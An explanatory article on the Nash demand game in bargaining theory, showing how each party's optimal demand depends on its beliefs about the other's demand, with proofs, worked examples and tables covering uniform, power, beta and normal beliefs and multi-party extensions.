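# How bargaining outcomes depend on beliefs about a counterpart's demands

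## What is a demand game, and where do beliefs enter it?

In game theory, a demand game is a model of bargaining in which two parties simultaneously state how much they want of something they could share. If both demands can be met, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, there is no deal and each party gets its fallback payoff (also called the "disagreement payoff"), which is what it would have had without an agreement. John Nash introduced the game in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), and most of the literature calls it the Nash demand game.

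Neither party can wait to see what the other does, so each party's best demand depends on what it expects the other to ask for. The more it expects the other to ask for, the less it can demand without risking getting nothing.

### The rules, with a pie of 100

Suppose parties A and B can divide a pie of 100, and both have a fallback payoff of zero. A demands 60. What happens next depends on B:

| A demands | B demands | Total | A gets | B gets | Outcome |
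|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 30 | Compatible, with 10 unclaimed |
| 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 40 | Compatible and efficient |
| 60 | 50 | 110 | 0 | 0 | Breakdown |

When B raises its demand from 40 to 50, A loses its entire 60, even though A's demand hasn't changed. This sudden loss makes the game difficult to play. Without it, both parties would demand everything, since demanding more would carry no risk.

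Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, call an unclaimed remainder like the 10 in the top row a strange outcome for successful bargaining, and they discuss other rules. One splits the leftover equally, which would turn 60 and 30 into 65 and 35. Another divides the whole pie in proportion to the demands, which gives about 67 and 33. Nash's game uses neither rule, so a party that asks for too little goes without the rest.

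Real negotiators who demanded 60 and 50 would usually keep talking. The demand game rules that out, so it fits best where both sides can commit to a take-it-or-leave-it position. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, say that the game captures the essence of such situations, but they share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that bargainers can often make such commitments. A party can announce that an offer is final, but the other side can dismiss it as bluster.

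### Utility, the frontier and the Nash solution

What matters to a bargainer is how much it values what it gets, whether that is pie, money or something else. Game theorists measure this with utility, a number assigned to each outcome so that the utility of a gamble equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) gives the example of a Mr. Smith who will get a Buick or a Cadillac depending on a coin toss, and who values this prospect exactly halfway between the two cars. Utility has no natural zero or unit, much like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Nash set the zero at the outcome in which the parties fail to cooperate and did not fix the unit.

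Every possible deal then corresponds to a pair of utilities, one for each party, and these pairs make up the feasible set. Nash assumed that this set is bounded, includes its own edge and is convex, which means that the straight line between any two feasible points is also feasible. Convexity is a mild assumption because the parties can always agree to let a lottery choose between two deals. The frontier is the part of the edge where neither party can gain without the other losing. If both parties value every unit of the pie equally, the frontier is the straight line on which their shares add up to 100. If a party values each additional unit less than the last, the frontier bows outward.

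Nash proposed a single point on this frontier as the solution to the bargaining problem. Write u₁ and u₂ for the parties' utilities from a deal and d₁ and d₂ for their fallback payoffs. The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

with neither party below its fallback. In the pie example an even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, while 60 and 40 gives 2,400 and 90 and 10 only 900, so the solution is 50 each. If A had a fallback of 20, the product (x − 20)(100 − x) would peak at x = 60, where both parties gain 40 over what they would have had anyway. Attitudes to risk matter as well. Suppose that both fallbacks are zero again and that B's utility is the square root of its share, which makes B averse to gambles. The solution then gives A two thirds of the pie. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, finds an effect in the same direction in a different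 model, where tougher bargaining raises the risk of breakdown: the more risk-averse party ends up with the smaller share.

Nash derived the product formula from four axioms. No feasible deal is better for both parties than the one chosen (efficiency), and parties in mirror-image positions gain equally (symmetry). Removing deals the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome (independence), and neither does changing the units of a party's utility (scale invariance).

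To prove this, he chooses units so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the whole line segment from it to (1, 1) feasible, and the product would exceed 1 somewhere on that segment. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. The only point in that square that is both efficient and symmetric is (1, 1), so it is the square's solution. The actual feasible set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is its solution too.

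Nash's own example shows why "equal gains" is not quite an accurate summary of the solution. Bill and Jack have no money and can only barter a few possessions. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. These numbers don't show that Bill gained more than Jack, because the units are arbitrary. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double the product for every possible trade, so the same trade would still be best. Where the parties can pay each other in money, and value money roughly in proportion to the amount, the solution does give them equal profits.

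### Why equilibrium does not say who gets what

The axioms describe the agreement two rational bargainers should reach, but not how they would reach it. In the RAND version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash described a second way to find a solution, which is to model the negotiation itself as a game in which the parties choose their moves separately, and work out the outcome. The demand game is one such model.

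The standard tool for such games is Nash's (1951) equilibrium point. *Non-Cooperative Games* assumes that each participant acts independently and without communicating with the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per participant, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

Demands of 60 from A and 40 from B are an equilibrium. If A asks for 61 instead, the total is 101 and A gets nothing. If A asks for 59, it gets 59. A therefore has no reason to change its demand, and neither does B. The same is true at 50 and 50, at 75 and 25, at 99 and 1, and at every other efficient split that gives each party at least its fallback. Kamijo (2023), in *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game*, states this for a pie of any size M: the efficient equilibria are all the pairs of demands that add up to M and give each party at least its fallback. A fallback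 of 20 for A therefore rules out only the splits that give A less than 20.

Some pairs of demands are not equilibria. If A demands 60 and B demands 30, B could have asked for 40. If A demands 60 and B demands 50, B could have come down to 40 and received it. But Anbarci, Rong and Roy point out in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution* that it is also an equilibrium for both parties to demand the maximum. When B asks for all 100, A gets nothing whatever it asks for, so A may as well ask for 100 too. Breakdown can therefore be an equilibrium, along with every efficient division of the pie.

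The reasoning is circular. A asks for 60 because B asks for 40, and B asks for 40 because A asks for 60. If both had expected an even split, the same logic would have led each to ask for 50. The parties cannot tell from the rules which of these situations they are in. In 1953, Nash addressed this problem by making the exact position of the frontier slightly uncertain.

### Choosing a demand from a belief

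*A one-shot bargaining problem* (Anbar and Kalai, 1978) studies parties who each make one irreversible claim that may fail. According to *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization* (Nakayama, 1988), each party in this model starts with a belief, a probability distribution over what the other will demand, and picks the demand with the highest expected payoff. The belief does not have to be correct.

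Set the size of the pie to 1 and write F(y) for the probability, in A's judgement, that B will demand y or less. If A demands x, the demands are compatible whenever B asks for no more than the remaining 1 − x. A's acceptance probability is therefore F(1 − x). With a fallback payoff of zero, A's problem is to choose x to maximise

x · F(1 − x).

A higher x makes the first factor larger but leaves less for B, so the second factor falls or stays the same. (Nakayama's version covers frontiers of other shapes by replacing 1 − x with the most that B can get when A gets x.) If A has a fallback of d, its expected payoff is d + (x − d) · F(1 − x), and it loses only x − d if bargaining breaks down.

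To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the pie is again 100 and A thinks B will ask for 40 with probability 0.3, 50 with probability 0.6 and 60 with probability 0.1. If A demands 40, A is certain to get it. A demand of 50 fails only if B asks for 60, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 50 = 45. A demand of 60 succeeds only if B asks for 40, so its expected payoff is 0.3 × 60 = 18. A's best choice is therefore 50. Demanding 55 is worse than demanding 60, because it is equally likely to succeed and pays less.

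If A is more optimistic and assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 to the same three demands, asking for 60 has an expected payoff of 48, against 47.5 for asking for 50, so A should ask for 60. If B holds the same optimistic belief about A, B will also ask for 60, and both will get nothing. Nakayama notes that two demands that are each optimal given the party's own belief may be inefficient together, or even infeasible, depending on the two beliefs. He also reports Anbar and Kalai's finding that uniform beliefs, which treat every demand as equally likely, lead both parties to the Nash solution.

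When the belief is spread smoothly over many possible demands, the trade-off takes a neat form. Raising the demand by a tiny amount earns A that amount with probability F(1 − x). It also puts A's whole share x at risk in the cases where B's demand falls in the thin slice that A has just ruled out. At the best demand, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two effects cancel:

F(1 − x) = x · F′(1 − x),

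where F′ is the density of the belief, that is, how much probability it places around a given demand.

The equilibria of the previous section are an extreme case of this framework. In an efficient equilibrium, each player is in effect certain of the other's demand and correct about it. For example, if A is certain that B will demand 0.4, F jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.4 and A's best demand is 0.6. If B is equally certain that A will demand 0.6, B's best demand is 0.4.

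The calculation is this simple because of the rule about unclaimed pie. As Connell and Rasmusen observe, the other side's demand affects a party's payoff in Nash's game only by causing breakdown, so A needs only one probability to evaluate a given demand. If the parties shared the pie in proportion to their demands, A would also have to consider how far below the limit B's demand was likely to fall.

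### What a party can be unsure of

A may know B's preferences, B's fallback and the exact size of the pie, and still not know whether B will ask for 40 or 50, since both demands are part of some equilibrium. In *Robustness to strategic uncertainty*, Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010) model uncertainty about the other party's choice as a smooth probability distribution over the possible choices, and apply the model to the demand game, among others.

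A may also be unsure of B's private circumstances, such as how well B would do without a deal. Suppose B's fallback is either 10 or 50 and only B knows which. If it is 50, B has no reason to ask for less than 50, and a demand of 60 from A will fail. A's doubts about B's situation therefore affect its belief about B's demand, and F can represent that belief. Connell and Rasmusen mention that such bargaining characteristically goes wrong when a party refuses to back down because it mistakenly thinks that the other's payoffs will lead it to accept. Binmore and colleagues note that economists often analyse this version of the game as a "sealed-bid double auction".

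Uncertainty about the size of the pie is different because it can cause breakdown even when A predicts B's demand perfectly. Binmore and colleagues describe the uncertainty in Nash's 1953 argument as this type, with both parties assigning the same probability to any given pair of demands being feasible. Suppose A knows that B will ask for 40, but the pie could be 95, 100 or 105, each with probability one third. Asking for 60 succeeds two times in three and is worth 40 on average. Asking for 55 always succeeds, so it is the better demand. Here F(1 − x) is no longer the acceptance probability, and A instead needs the probability that the two demands together do not exceed the pie.

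## Why does a uniform belief lead to the Nash solution?

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to make any demand in the possible range. The chance that B's demand is compatible with A's is then proportional to the utility that A's demand leaves for B. A's expected payoff is its own utility multiplied by this chance, so A maximises the product of the two utilities. If B holds the same belief about A, it maximises the same product, and each party demands its own part of the same deal, the Nash solution. This is the reasoning behind Anbar and Kalai's result.

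### The proof

We measure each party's payoff on a scale where its fallback is worth 0 and its best feasible outcome is worth 1. The frontier is y = g(x), where g(x) is the most B can get when A gets x. The function g falls as x rises, because giving A more leaves less for B.

A's uniform belief is F(y) = y. For instance, A thinks there is a 30% chance that B will demand 0.3 or less. If A demands x, the demands are compatible whenever B asks for g(x) or less, which A thinks will happen with probability F(g(x)) = g(x). A's expected payoff is therefore

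x · g(x).

The pair (x, g(x)) is a point on the frontier, and x · g(x) is the product of the two parties' utilities at that point. A compares demands by this product, so its best demand is the one that makes the product largest. Since both fallbacks are zero, the point with the largest product is the Nash solution (x\*, y\*), and A demands x\*.

If B likewise holds a uniform belief about A's demand, its expected payoff from demanding y is y · k(y), where k(y) is the most A can get when B gets y. This is again the product of the two utilities at a point on the same frontier, so B's best point is also (x\*, y\*), and B demands y\*. The two demands are compatible and nothing is left over.

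This last step requires that only one deal maximizes the product. Suppose the parties can choose between two deals, one worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B, the other worth 0.5 to A and 1 to B. Both have a product of 0.5. A is then indifferent between demanding 1, which it thinks will succeed half the time, and demanding 0.5, which it thinks is certain to succeed. B is in the same position. If both demand 1, bargaining breaks down, and if both demand 0.5, they leave gains unclaimed. Convexity rules out such ties. If the parties can toss a coin between the two deals, each can expect 0.75, which gives a product of 0.5625, now the only maximum. More generally, the point halfway between any two frontier points with equal products has a higher product than either.

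At the Nash solution on a smooth frontier, a 1% increase in A's demand lowers its acceptance probability by about 1%, so A gains nothing from a small change in either direction. The same is true for B.

When the fallbacks are not zero, each party's belief has to start at the other's fallback. Take the pie of 100 again, with a fallback of 20 for A and zero for B. B can ask for anything from 0 to 80, since A won't accept less than 20. With a uniform belief over that range, a demand of x gives A an expected gain over its fallback of

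(x − 20) · (100 − x)/80,

which is the Nash product from the earlier example divided by 80, so it also peaks at x = 60. B expects A to demand something between 20 and 100, so B's expected payoff from demanding y is y · (80 − y)/80, which is largest at y = 40. The demands add up to 100.

The top of the range matters much less than the bottom. If A thought B might ask for as much as 200, every acceptance probability would shrink by the same proportion and A would still demand 60. But changing the bottom of the range changes A's best demand. Nakayama points out that if B would still get something even when A got the most it possibly could, A may doubt that B would ever ask for less than that amount. In the coin-toss example, B gets at least 0.5 from every efficient deal. If A therefore rules out lower demands and spreads its belief evenly from 0.5 to 1, its best demand falls from 0.75 to 0.5.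 If B reasons the same way, both ask for 0.5 and miss the coin toss, which would have been worth 0.75 to each of them.

### What the product means

Economists have often found the Nash product hard to interpret. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019), in *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining*, quote a complaint by Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson that it is unclear what multiplying two people's utilities means. The demand game with uniform beliefs offers one interpretation, in which each player's own utility is the payoff and the other player's utility is the probability of receiving it.

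Bastianello and LiCalzi propose another answer, in which a mediator can suggest a division but can't impose it. Each party accepts if its share meets a private target, and the mediator wants to maximise the chance that both accept. If the mediator thinks the targets are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the parties accept shares of x and 1 − x with probabilities x and 1 − x. The chance that both accept is therefore x(1 − x), which is highest at an even split, so the mediator suggests that.

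Multiplying the probabilities works only because the targets are independent. Suppose instead that the mediator is sure the first party has the higher target but otherwise considers all pairs of targets equally likely. The best proposal then gives the first party 2/3 of the cake, but a mediator who multiplied the two separate acceptance probabilities would give the first party about 0.71 of it. This problem doesn't arise in the two-party demand game, because each party is uncertain only about the other's demand.

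Bastianello and LiCalzi credit the economist Alvin Roth with identifying a problem in the uniform-belief argument. In 1979, Roth presented the argument as a decision problem for a single bargainer, and noted that the two bargainers' expectations become inconsistent when their decision problems are put side by side. With an evenly valued pie, A demands half and thinks it has a 50% chance of getting it, and B does the same. But the deal is certain, because neither chooses its demand at random. If A worked through B's reasoning, it would have to give up its uniform belief, but it could keep its demand, because half is also the best response to a demand for half. The mediator model avoids this inconsistency because only the mediator's beliefs matter.

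### Why the belief must be uniform in utility

In the proof, A's belief is about how much utility B will ask for. A negotiator would more naturally think about what share of the pie B will ask for, and a belief that is uniform over shares is usually not uniform over utilities.

Take the earlier case in which B's utility is the square root of its share and A's utility equals its share, now with a pie of size 1. If A gets x, then B gets a share of 1 − x, which is worth √(1 − x) to it. With a uniform belief about B's utility, A maximises

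x · √(1 − x),

which is largest at x = 2/3. If B demands utility y, it is asking for a share of y², which leaves 1 − y² for A. B therefore maximises y(1 − y²), which is largest when y² = 1/3. A asks for two thirds of the pie and B asks for one third, as in the Nash solution.

If both parties' beliefs are instead uniform over shares, A maximises x(1 − x) and asks for half. B still asks for a third, because A's utility equals A's share and so B's calculation doesn't change.

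| Belief is uniform over | A's share | B's share | Unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other's utility | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The other's share | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

A asks for more when its belief is uniform over B's utility than when it is uniform over shares, because it expects B to ask for less. A quarter of the pie gives B half of its maximum utility, since √(1/4) = 1/2. If A thinks every level of utility is equally likely, it thinks there is a 50% chance that B will ask for a quarter of the pie or less. With a belief that is uniform over shares, that chance is only 25%.

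B asks for only a third in both cases because it is risk-averse. A larger share adds relatively little to B's utility, but asking for it lowers the chance of a deal as much as it would for anyone else. When A's belief is uniform over shares, A doesn't account for B's caution, so a sixth of the pie is left unclaimed.

Like the Nash solution, a belief that is uniform in utility does not depend on the units in which utility is measured. Bastianello and LiCalzi give the example of a cake that is worth 1 euro to A and either 1 euro or 1,000 euros to B, where both parties are risk-neutral. Multiplying B's utilities by 1,000 stretches the range of B's possible demands by the same factor, so A still thinks there is a 50% chance that B will ask for half the cake or less. A real negotiator might well expect someone with 1,000 euros at stake to behave differently, and the mediator in their model can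 take this into account.

### What each party needs to know

The parties don't need to communicate for this result to hold. They also don't need common knowledge, where each knows the relevant facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. A doesn't have to know what B believes about A, or even whether B is rational. Each party solves its own problem once, without having to find a best response to the other's actual demand. The two demands form a Nash equilibrium, but the parties reach it without reasoning about equilibrium. The result can therefore pick out one of the many efficient equilibria, which the equilibrium concept alone could not do.

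Both parties have to hold uniform beliefs. If only A does, A still demands x\*, but B may demand too much or too little. Anbar and Kalai also worked out which other pairs of beliefs always lead to an efficient deal.

The parties also need to know a lot about the bargaining problem. To calculate g(x), A must know what deals are possible and how much B values each one, including B's attitude to risk. If A wrongly thinks in the square-root example that B's utility equals B's share, A asks for half of the pie, as it did when its belief was uniform over shares, and a sixth again goes unclaimed.

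Mistakes about a counterpart's fallback can be worse. When A and B split a pie of 100 and A has a fallback of 20, B asks for 40 if it knows about the fallback. If B thinks A's fallback is zero, it treats every demand by A from 0 to 100 as equally likely and asks for 50. A still asks for 60. The demands total 110, more than the pie, so the deal fails.

### Three or more parties

Many negotiations involve more than two parties, such as an employer bargaining with two unions, or several firms dividing the profits of a cartel. The economist John Harsanyi studied the natural extension of the Nash solution to these cases, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks. In *On the N-Player Bargaining Problem*, Glycopantis and Muir (1997) ask whether uniform beliefs lead to this solution too. They had obtained the two-party result in 1994, using what they called the uniform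 density approach. They justified this by arguing that a party with no information about its opponent's choices can treat them all as equally likely.

The method extends directly to dividing a cake. Suppose three parties value cake equally and each thinks the other two will make independent, uniformly distributed demands between 0 and 1. If A demands x, the other two demands must add up to no more than 1 − x. Picture those two demands as a point in a square with sides of length 1. The points that leave enough for A form a right triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 1 − x and an area of (1 − x)²/2. This area is A's acceptance probability, so A maximises

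x · (1 − x)²/2,

which is largest at x = 1/3. With N parties, the probability that the other N − 1 demands leave at least x is (1 − x)^(N−1) divided by a constant, (N − 1)!. The constant has no effect on the best demand, so each party maximises

x · (1 − x)^(N−1).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − x = (N − 1)x, so x = 1/N. The demands add up to exactly one cake.

The inconsistency that Roth noted becomes extreme as the number of parties grows. With three parties, each thinks its demand has a 22% chance of success. With ten, each asks for a tenth of the cake and thinks the chance of a deal is about one in a million, yet all ten get what they asked for.

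Glycopantis and Muir find that this direct extension works only for certain games. It can fail even after a small change to the cake problem. Suppose there are three parties, A, B and C, and C has no use for more than half the cake. The solution that maximises the product is still a third each, because C's limit doesn't affect that division. But A now expects C to demand between 0 and 1/2. If A demands a share x of up to 1/2, the probability that its demand is met is 3/4 − x, so its best demand is 3/8. B reasons the same way and also asks for 3/8. C faces two parties without limits, so it asks for 1/3 as before. The three demands add up to 13/12 of the cake, so bargaining breaks down.

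With two parties, A's acceptance probability is proportional to the most that B could get, which is B's term in the Nash product. With three, the probability depends on all the combinations of demands that B and C could make, while the product depends only on what they get in one deal. When the parties divide an ordinary cake, the two measures still rise and fall together as A changes its demand, but with C's limit they no longer do.

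Glycopantis and Muir avoid this problem by having each party think about one opponent at a time. Party A supposes that everyone except B will take some fixed amount, and uses a uniform belief to work out what to demand from B. It repeats this for every amount the others might take, and for each of its other opponents. A then announces the only demand that is part of an efficient deal and is consistent with all of these two-party calculations.

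In the example with C's limit, suppose C takes z. A and B are left with 1 − z, and A should ask for half of it, so A and B get equal amounts. If B's amount is fixed instead, the same reasoning gives A and C equal amounts. The only efficient division that meets both conditions is a third each. B and C reach the same conclusion, and the deal succeeds.

This method works in all the games that Glycopantis and Muir consider. On a smooth frontier, a two-party Nash solution is the point where a small percentage gain for one party means an equal percentage loss for the other. If this holds between A and every other party, it also holds between all the others, and the product of everyone's gains is at its maximum. Since the feasible set is convex, there is only one such maximum.

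However, a party using this method is no longer choosing the demand with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs about everyone else. Glycopantis and Muir defend the method as a form of bounded rationality, in which the parties' limited ability to calculate lets them analyse only one opponent at a time. In the example with C's limit, analysing one opponent at a time helps, because A and B would each ask for 3/8 and get nothing if they could handle the full three-party calculation.

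## How does one party's best demand change when its belief is not uniform?

With a uniform belief, A asks for half of a pie that both parties value evenly. A usually asks for less than half if it expects B to ask for a lot, and more than half if it expects B to ask for little. But A's best demand depends on how quickly the chance of a deal falls as A asks for more, so the average demand it expects from B is a poor guide.

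### The 1% rule

Suppose the pie has size 1, both fallbacks are zero and each party's utility equals its share. A's best demand then satisfies the condition from the first section, F(1 − x) = x · f(1 − x), where f is the density of A's belief. Dividing both sides by x · F(1 − x) gives

1/x = f(1 − x) / F(1 − x).

The left side is the percentage rate at which A's demand grows, and the right side is the percentage rate at which the probability of acceptance falls. A should therefore keep raising its demand until a 1% increase lowers that probability by 1% of its current value (for example, from 50% to 49.5%). Beyond that point, the added risk outweighs the gain from asking for more.

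A shop that gets its stock for free would set its price in the same way, raising it until a further 1% increase would reduce its sales by 1%. Economists call this the point of unit elasticity. Leonardos, Melolidakis and Koki (2017), in *Monopoly Pricing in a Vertical Market with Demand Uncertainty*, find that a supplier with no production costs sets its price at this point when it doesn't know how much its customers will want.

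The equation gives the best demand only if A's expected payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. This always happens if f(y)/F(y) falls as y rises. A larger demand leaves less for B, so the right side of the equation rises while the left side falls, and the two sides can be equal only once. According to *Concavity and Convexity of Order Statistics in Sample Size* (2021), the uniform and normal distributions belong to a large family with this property. The property fails if A thinks B is especially likely to make one exact demand, and A then has to compare separate peaks.

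### High, low and limited expectations

A simple way to make a uniform belief more or less pessimistic is to raise it to a power. Nakayama's paper includes such beliefs, which have the form F(y) = y^h, where F(y) is the probability A assigns to B asking for y or less. With h = 1 the belief is uniform, so A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will ask for half or less. That chance falls to 25% with h = 2 and rises to 71% with h = 1/2.

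For a power belief, f(y)/F(y) = h/y. The condition for the best demand becomes 1/x = h/(1 − x), which gives

x = 1/(1 + h).

A therefore asks for 1/3 when h = 2 and for 2/3 when h = 1/2. To check the first answer, suppose A demands 0.5 when h = 2. Raising the demand by 1%, to 0.505, lowers the acceptance probability from 25% to 24.5%, a relative fall of 2%. This outweighs the 1% gain, so A should ask for less. At a demand of 1/3, a 1% increase lowers the acceptance probability by about 1%, which offsets the gain.

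The case h = 2 can also arise when B's negotiator and B's board each choose a figure independently and B demands the higher one. Suppose A's belief about each figure is uniform. B asks for y or less only if both figures are y or less, which has probability y · y = y². A should now ask for a third instead of a half, even though it knows no more about either figure than it knew about B's demand when its belief about that demand was uniform.

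With a power belief, A expects an average demand of h/(1 + h) from B, so A's best demand is exactly what this average would leave. That is a coincidence. It already fails if A's belief is uniform on a narrower range, from L to H. A demand of x then has an acceptance probability of (1 − x − L)/(H − L), as long as 1 − x lies in that range, and the expected payoff is largest at

x = (1 − L)/2.

The highest demand that A expects, H, does not appear in this formula, for the same reason that the top of the range dropped out of the earlier example with fallbacks. If A's belief is uniform from 0.2 to 0.8, A asks for 0.4, and it would ask for the same amount if the range went up to 1.

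The formula (1 − L)/2 gives too low a demand when H is low, because a demand of 1 − H is certain to succeed and A should never ask for less. If A's belief is uniform from 0 to 0.4, the formula gives 0.5, but B will always leave at least 0.6, so A should ask for 0.6. In general, A's best demand is the larger of (1 − L)/2 and 1 − H.

### Beliefs centred on an even split

A's best demand can be less than half even when A expects B to ask for half on average. Suppose A's belief about B's demand is uniform from L = 1/3 to H = 2/3. Then (1 − L)/2 and 1 − H both equal 1/3, so A should ask for a third of the pie. A is certain to get that third, whereas it would get half only half the time, for an expected payoff of 1/4.

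A asks for half if it is certain that B will ask for half, or if its belief about B's demand is uniform over the whole pie. It asks for less when its belief is between these two. As the range of demands it considers possible widens around 1/2, A first lowers its own demand to guarantee a deal. Once the range is wider than 1/3 to 2/3, guaranteeing a deal would mean asking for too little, so A's demand starts to rise again.

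If A's belief about B's demand is smooth and symmetric around 1/2, a demand of 1/2 has a 50% chance of being accepted. Raising this demand by 1% lowers that chance by about f(1/2)% of its value, where f is the density of A's belief. If the belief is more concentrated around 1/2 than a uniform belief, f(1/2) is above 1 and A gains by asking for less than half. If A instead thinks B is likely to be either very modest or very greedy, f(1/2) is below 1 and A gains by asking for more than half.

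A common example of a belief with a single hump is the Beta(2,2) distribution, whose density is 6y(1 − y). It is zero at both ends of the range and reaches 1.5 in the middle. With this belief, A's expected payoff is

x(1 − x)²(1 + 2x),

and setting its derivative to zero gives 8x² − x − 1 = 0. The solution is x = (1 + √33)/16, or about 0.42. The opposite case is the Beta(1/2,1/2) distribution, whose density is highest at the two ends. A's best demand is then about 0.63.

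A's best demand stays below half even when A can predict B's demand quite accurately. Suppose A's belief is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so A is about 95% sure that B will ask for between 0.4 and 0.6. A's best demand is again about 0.42. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it rises to 0.476, which still leaves a safety margin of more than two standard deviations below 0.5.

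A needs this margin because asking for too much lowers its expected payoff more than asking for too little by the same amount. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the best demand of 0.42 has an expected payoff of about 0.40. Asking for 0.08 more reduces that to 0.25, because half of A's deals then fail, while asking for 0.08 less reduces it only to 0.34.

| A's belief about B's demand | Average | A's best demand | Acceptance probability |
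|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Power belief, h = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 44% |
| Power belief, h = 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 58% |
| Uniform from 0.2 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Uniform from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Uniform from 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 100% |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 62% |
| Beta(1/2,1/2) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 42% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 94% |
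| Normal, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.476 | 99% |

Six of the non-uniform beliefs put B's average demand at or near 0.50, which gives A no reason to think B is greedy, yet A's best demand ranges from 0.33 to 0.63 across them.

### A demand that B is especially likely to make

A may think one demand is especially likely, for example because B has announced that it wants 60% of the pie or because 60% is customary. Suppose A assigns probability p to B demanding exactly 60%, and spreads the remaining probability uniformly over all possible demands.

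A now has two sensible options. If it asks for 0.5, it gets no deal when B demands 0.6, and its expected payoff is (1 − p) × 0.25. If it asks for 0.4, it gets a deal in that case too, and its expected payoff is (1 − p) × 0.24 + p × 0.4. A's best demand therefore drops straight from 0.5 to 0.4 once p exceeds 0.01/0.41, or about 2.4%.

A gains nothing from a compromise such as 0.45, because it still fails if B demands 0.6 and has a lower expected payoff than 0.5 if B demands something else. The threshold is low because A's expected payoff under a uniform belief is almost flat near its peak, so lowering the demand from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces that payoff by only 0.01.

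More extreme demands need to be much more likely before A gives in to them. If D is the demand that stands out, and D is above 1/2, giving in costs A (D − 1/2)² when its uniform belief applies and gains it 1 − D when B demands D. A should give in if

p · (1 − D) > (1 − p) · (D − 1/2)².

| Demand that stands out | A's demand if it gives in | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 12% |
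| 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 62% |

If the demand that stands out is below half, A's best demand rises gradually with p. Suppose that demand is 0.4. A would already get a deal with it by asking for 0.5, and can ask for up to 0.6 without losing it. Since this part of A's acceptance probability is safe, A can take more risk with the rest. Its best demand is 1/(2(1 − p)), which rises from 0.5 to 0.6 as p goes from 0 to 1/6. For larger p it stays at 0.6, because any higher demand would fail if B asked for 0.4.

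If B's most likely demand is exactly half, A should ask for half whatever the value of p. This follows from a more general condition in Nakayama's paper, which compares F(y) with y, the value it would have under a uniform belief. A's expected payoff can be written as

x(1 − x) · [F(1 − x)/(1 − x)].

The first part is largest at x = 1/2. If F(y)/y is also largest at y = 1/2, no other demand can do better. A belief can therefore differ a lot from a uniform one and still lead to an even split.

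However, this holds only if A expects an exact demand. If A thinks B will ask for *about* half, with a standard deviation of 0.01, B might ask for slightly more than half, and A's best demand falls to 0.476. A precise custom can therefore lead A to ask for more than a vague one would, even if both suggest an even split.

### When does expecting a tougher counterpart lower the demand?

Suppose A's belief about B's demand is normal with a standard deviation of 0.05. If A learns something that raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.6, its best demand falls from 0.42 to 0.33. But A should not always ask for less when it thinks higher demands from B have become more likely.

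A's best demand can rise even when A comes to expect larger demands from B. Suppose A starts with a uniform belief, then learns that B will demand 0.4 with probability 0.4 and the whole pie otherwise. Under the new belief, B is never more likely than before to demand a given amount or less, and is usually less likely to. The average demand that A expects rises from 0.5 to 0.76, but A's best demand also rises, from 0.5 to 0.6. If B demands the whole pie, A gets nothing whatever it does, so A should plan for the case where B demands 0.4 and ask for the remaining 0.6. A's expected payoff still falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24.

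Demands of 0.5 and 0.6 both fail if B asks for more than 0.5, so A can ignore those cases when choosing between them. The choice depends on how likely B is to ask for 0.4 or less, given that it asks for 0.5 or less. With the uniform belief, this probability is 80%, so asking for 0.6 is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, less than the 0.5 A gets by asking for 0.5. With the new belief, the probability is 100%, so asking for 0.6 is better. A now expects B to be tougher overall but more accommodating in the cases where either demand could succeed.

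The conclusion does hold under a stronger condition. Let F be A's old belief and G its new one. If the ratio G(y)/F(y) never falls as y rises, then A's best demand under G is no higher than under F.

The proof uses the fact that A's expected payoff under the new belief is its old expected payoff multiplied by this ratio:

x · G(1 − x) = [x · F(1 − x)] × [G(1 − x)/F(1 − x)].

Let x\* be A's best demand under F, and compare it with any higher demand. The first bracket cannot be larger at the higher demand, because x\* maximises it. The second bracket cannot be larger either, because a higher demand leaves less for B and the ratio does not rise when y falls. No demand above x\* can therefore do better than x\* under the new belief. (If several demands are equally good, the result applies to the lowest of them.)

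In the counterexample, the ratio is zero until y reaches 0.4, where it jumps to 1. It then falls towards 0.4 as y approaches 1, so the condition fails. For power beliefs, the ratio of y² to y is y, which always rises. The ratio also rises when A raises the lower end of a uniform belief but keeps the upper end fixed.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If A puts a 3% probability on a demand of exactly 0.6, the ratio of its new belief to its uniform one jumps at 0.6 and then falls. This violates the condition, but A's best demand still drops to 0.4.

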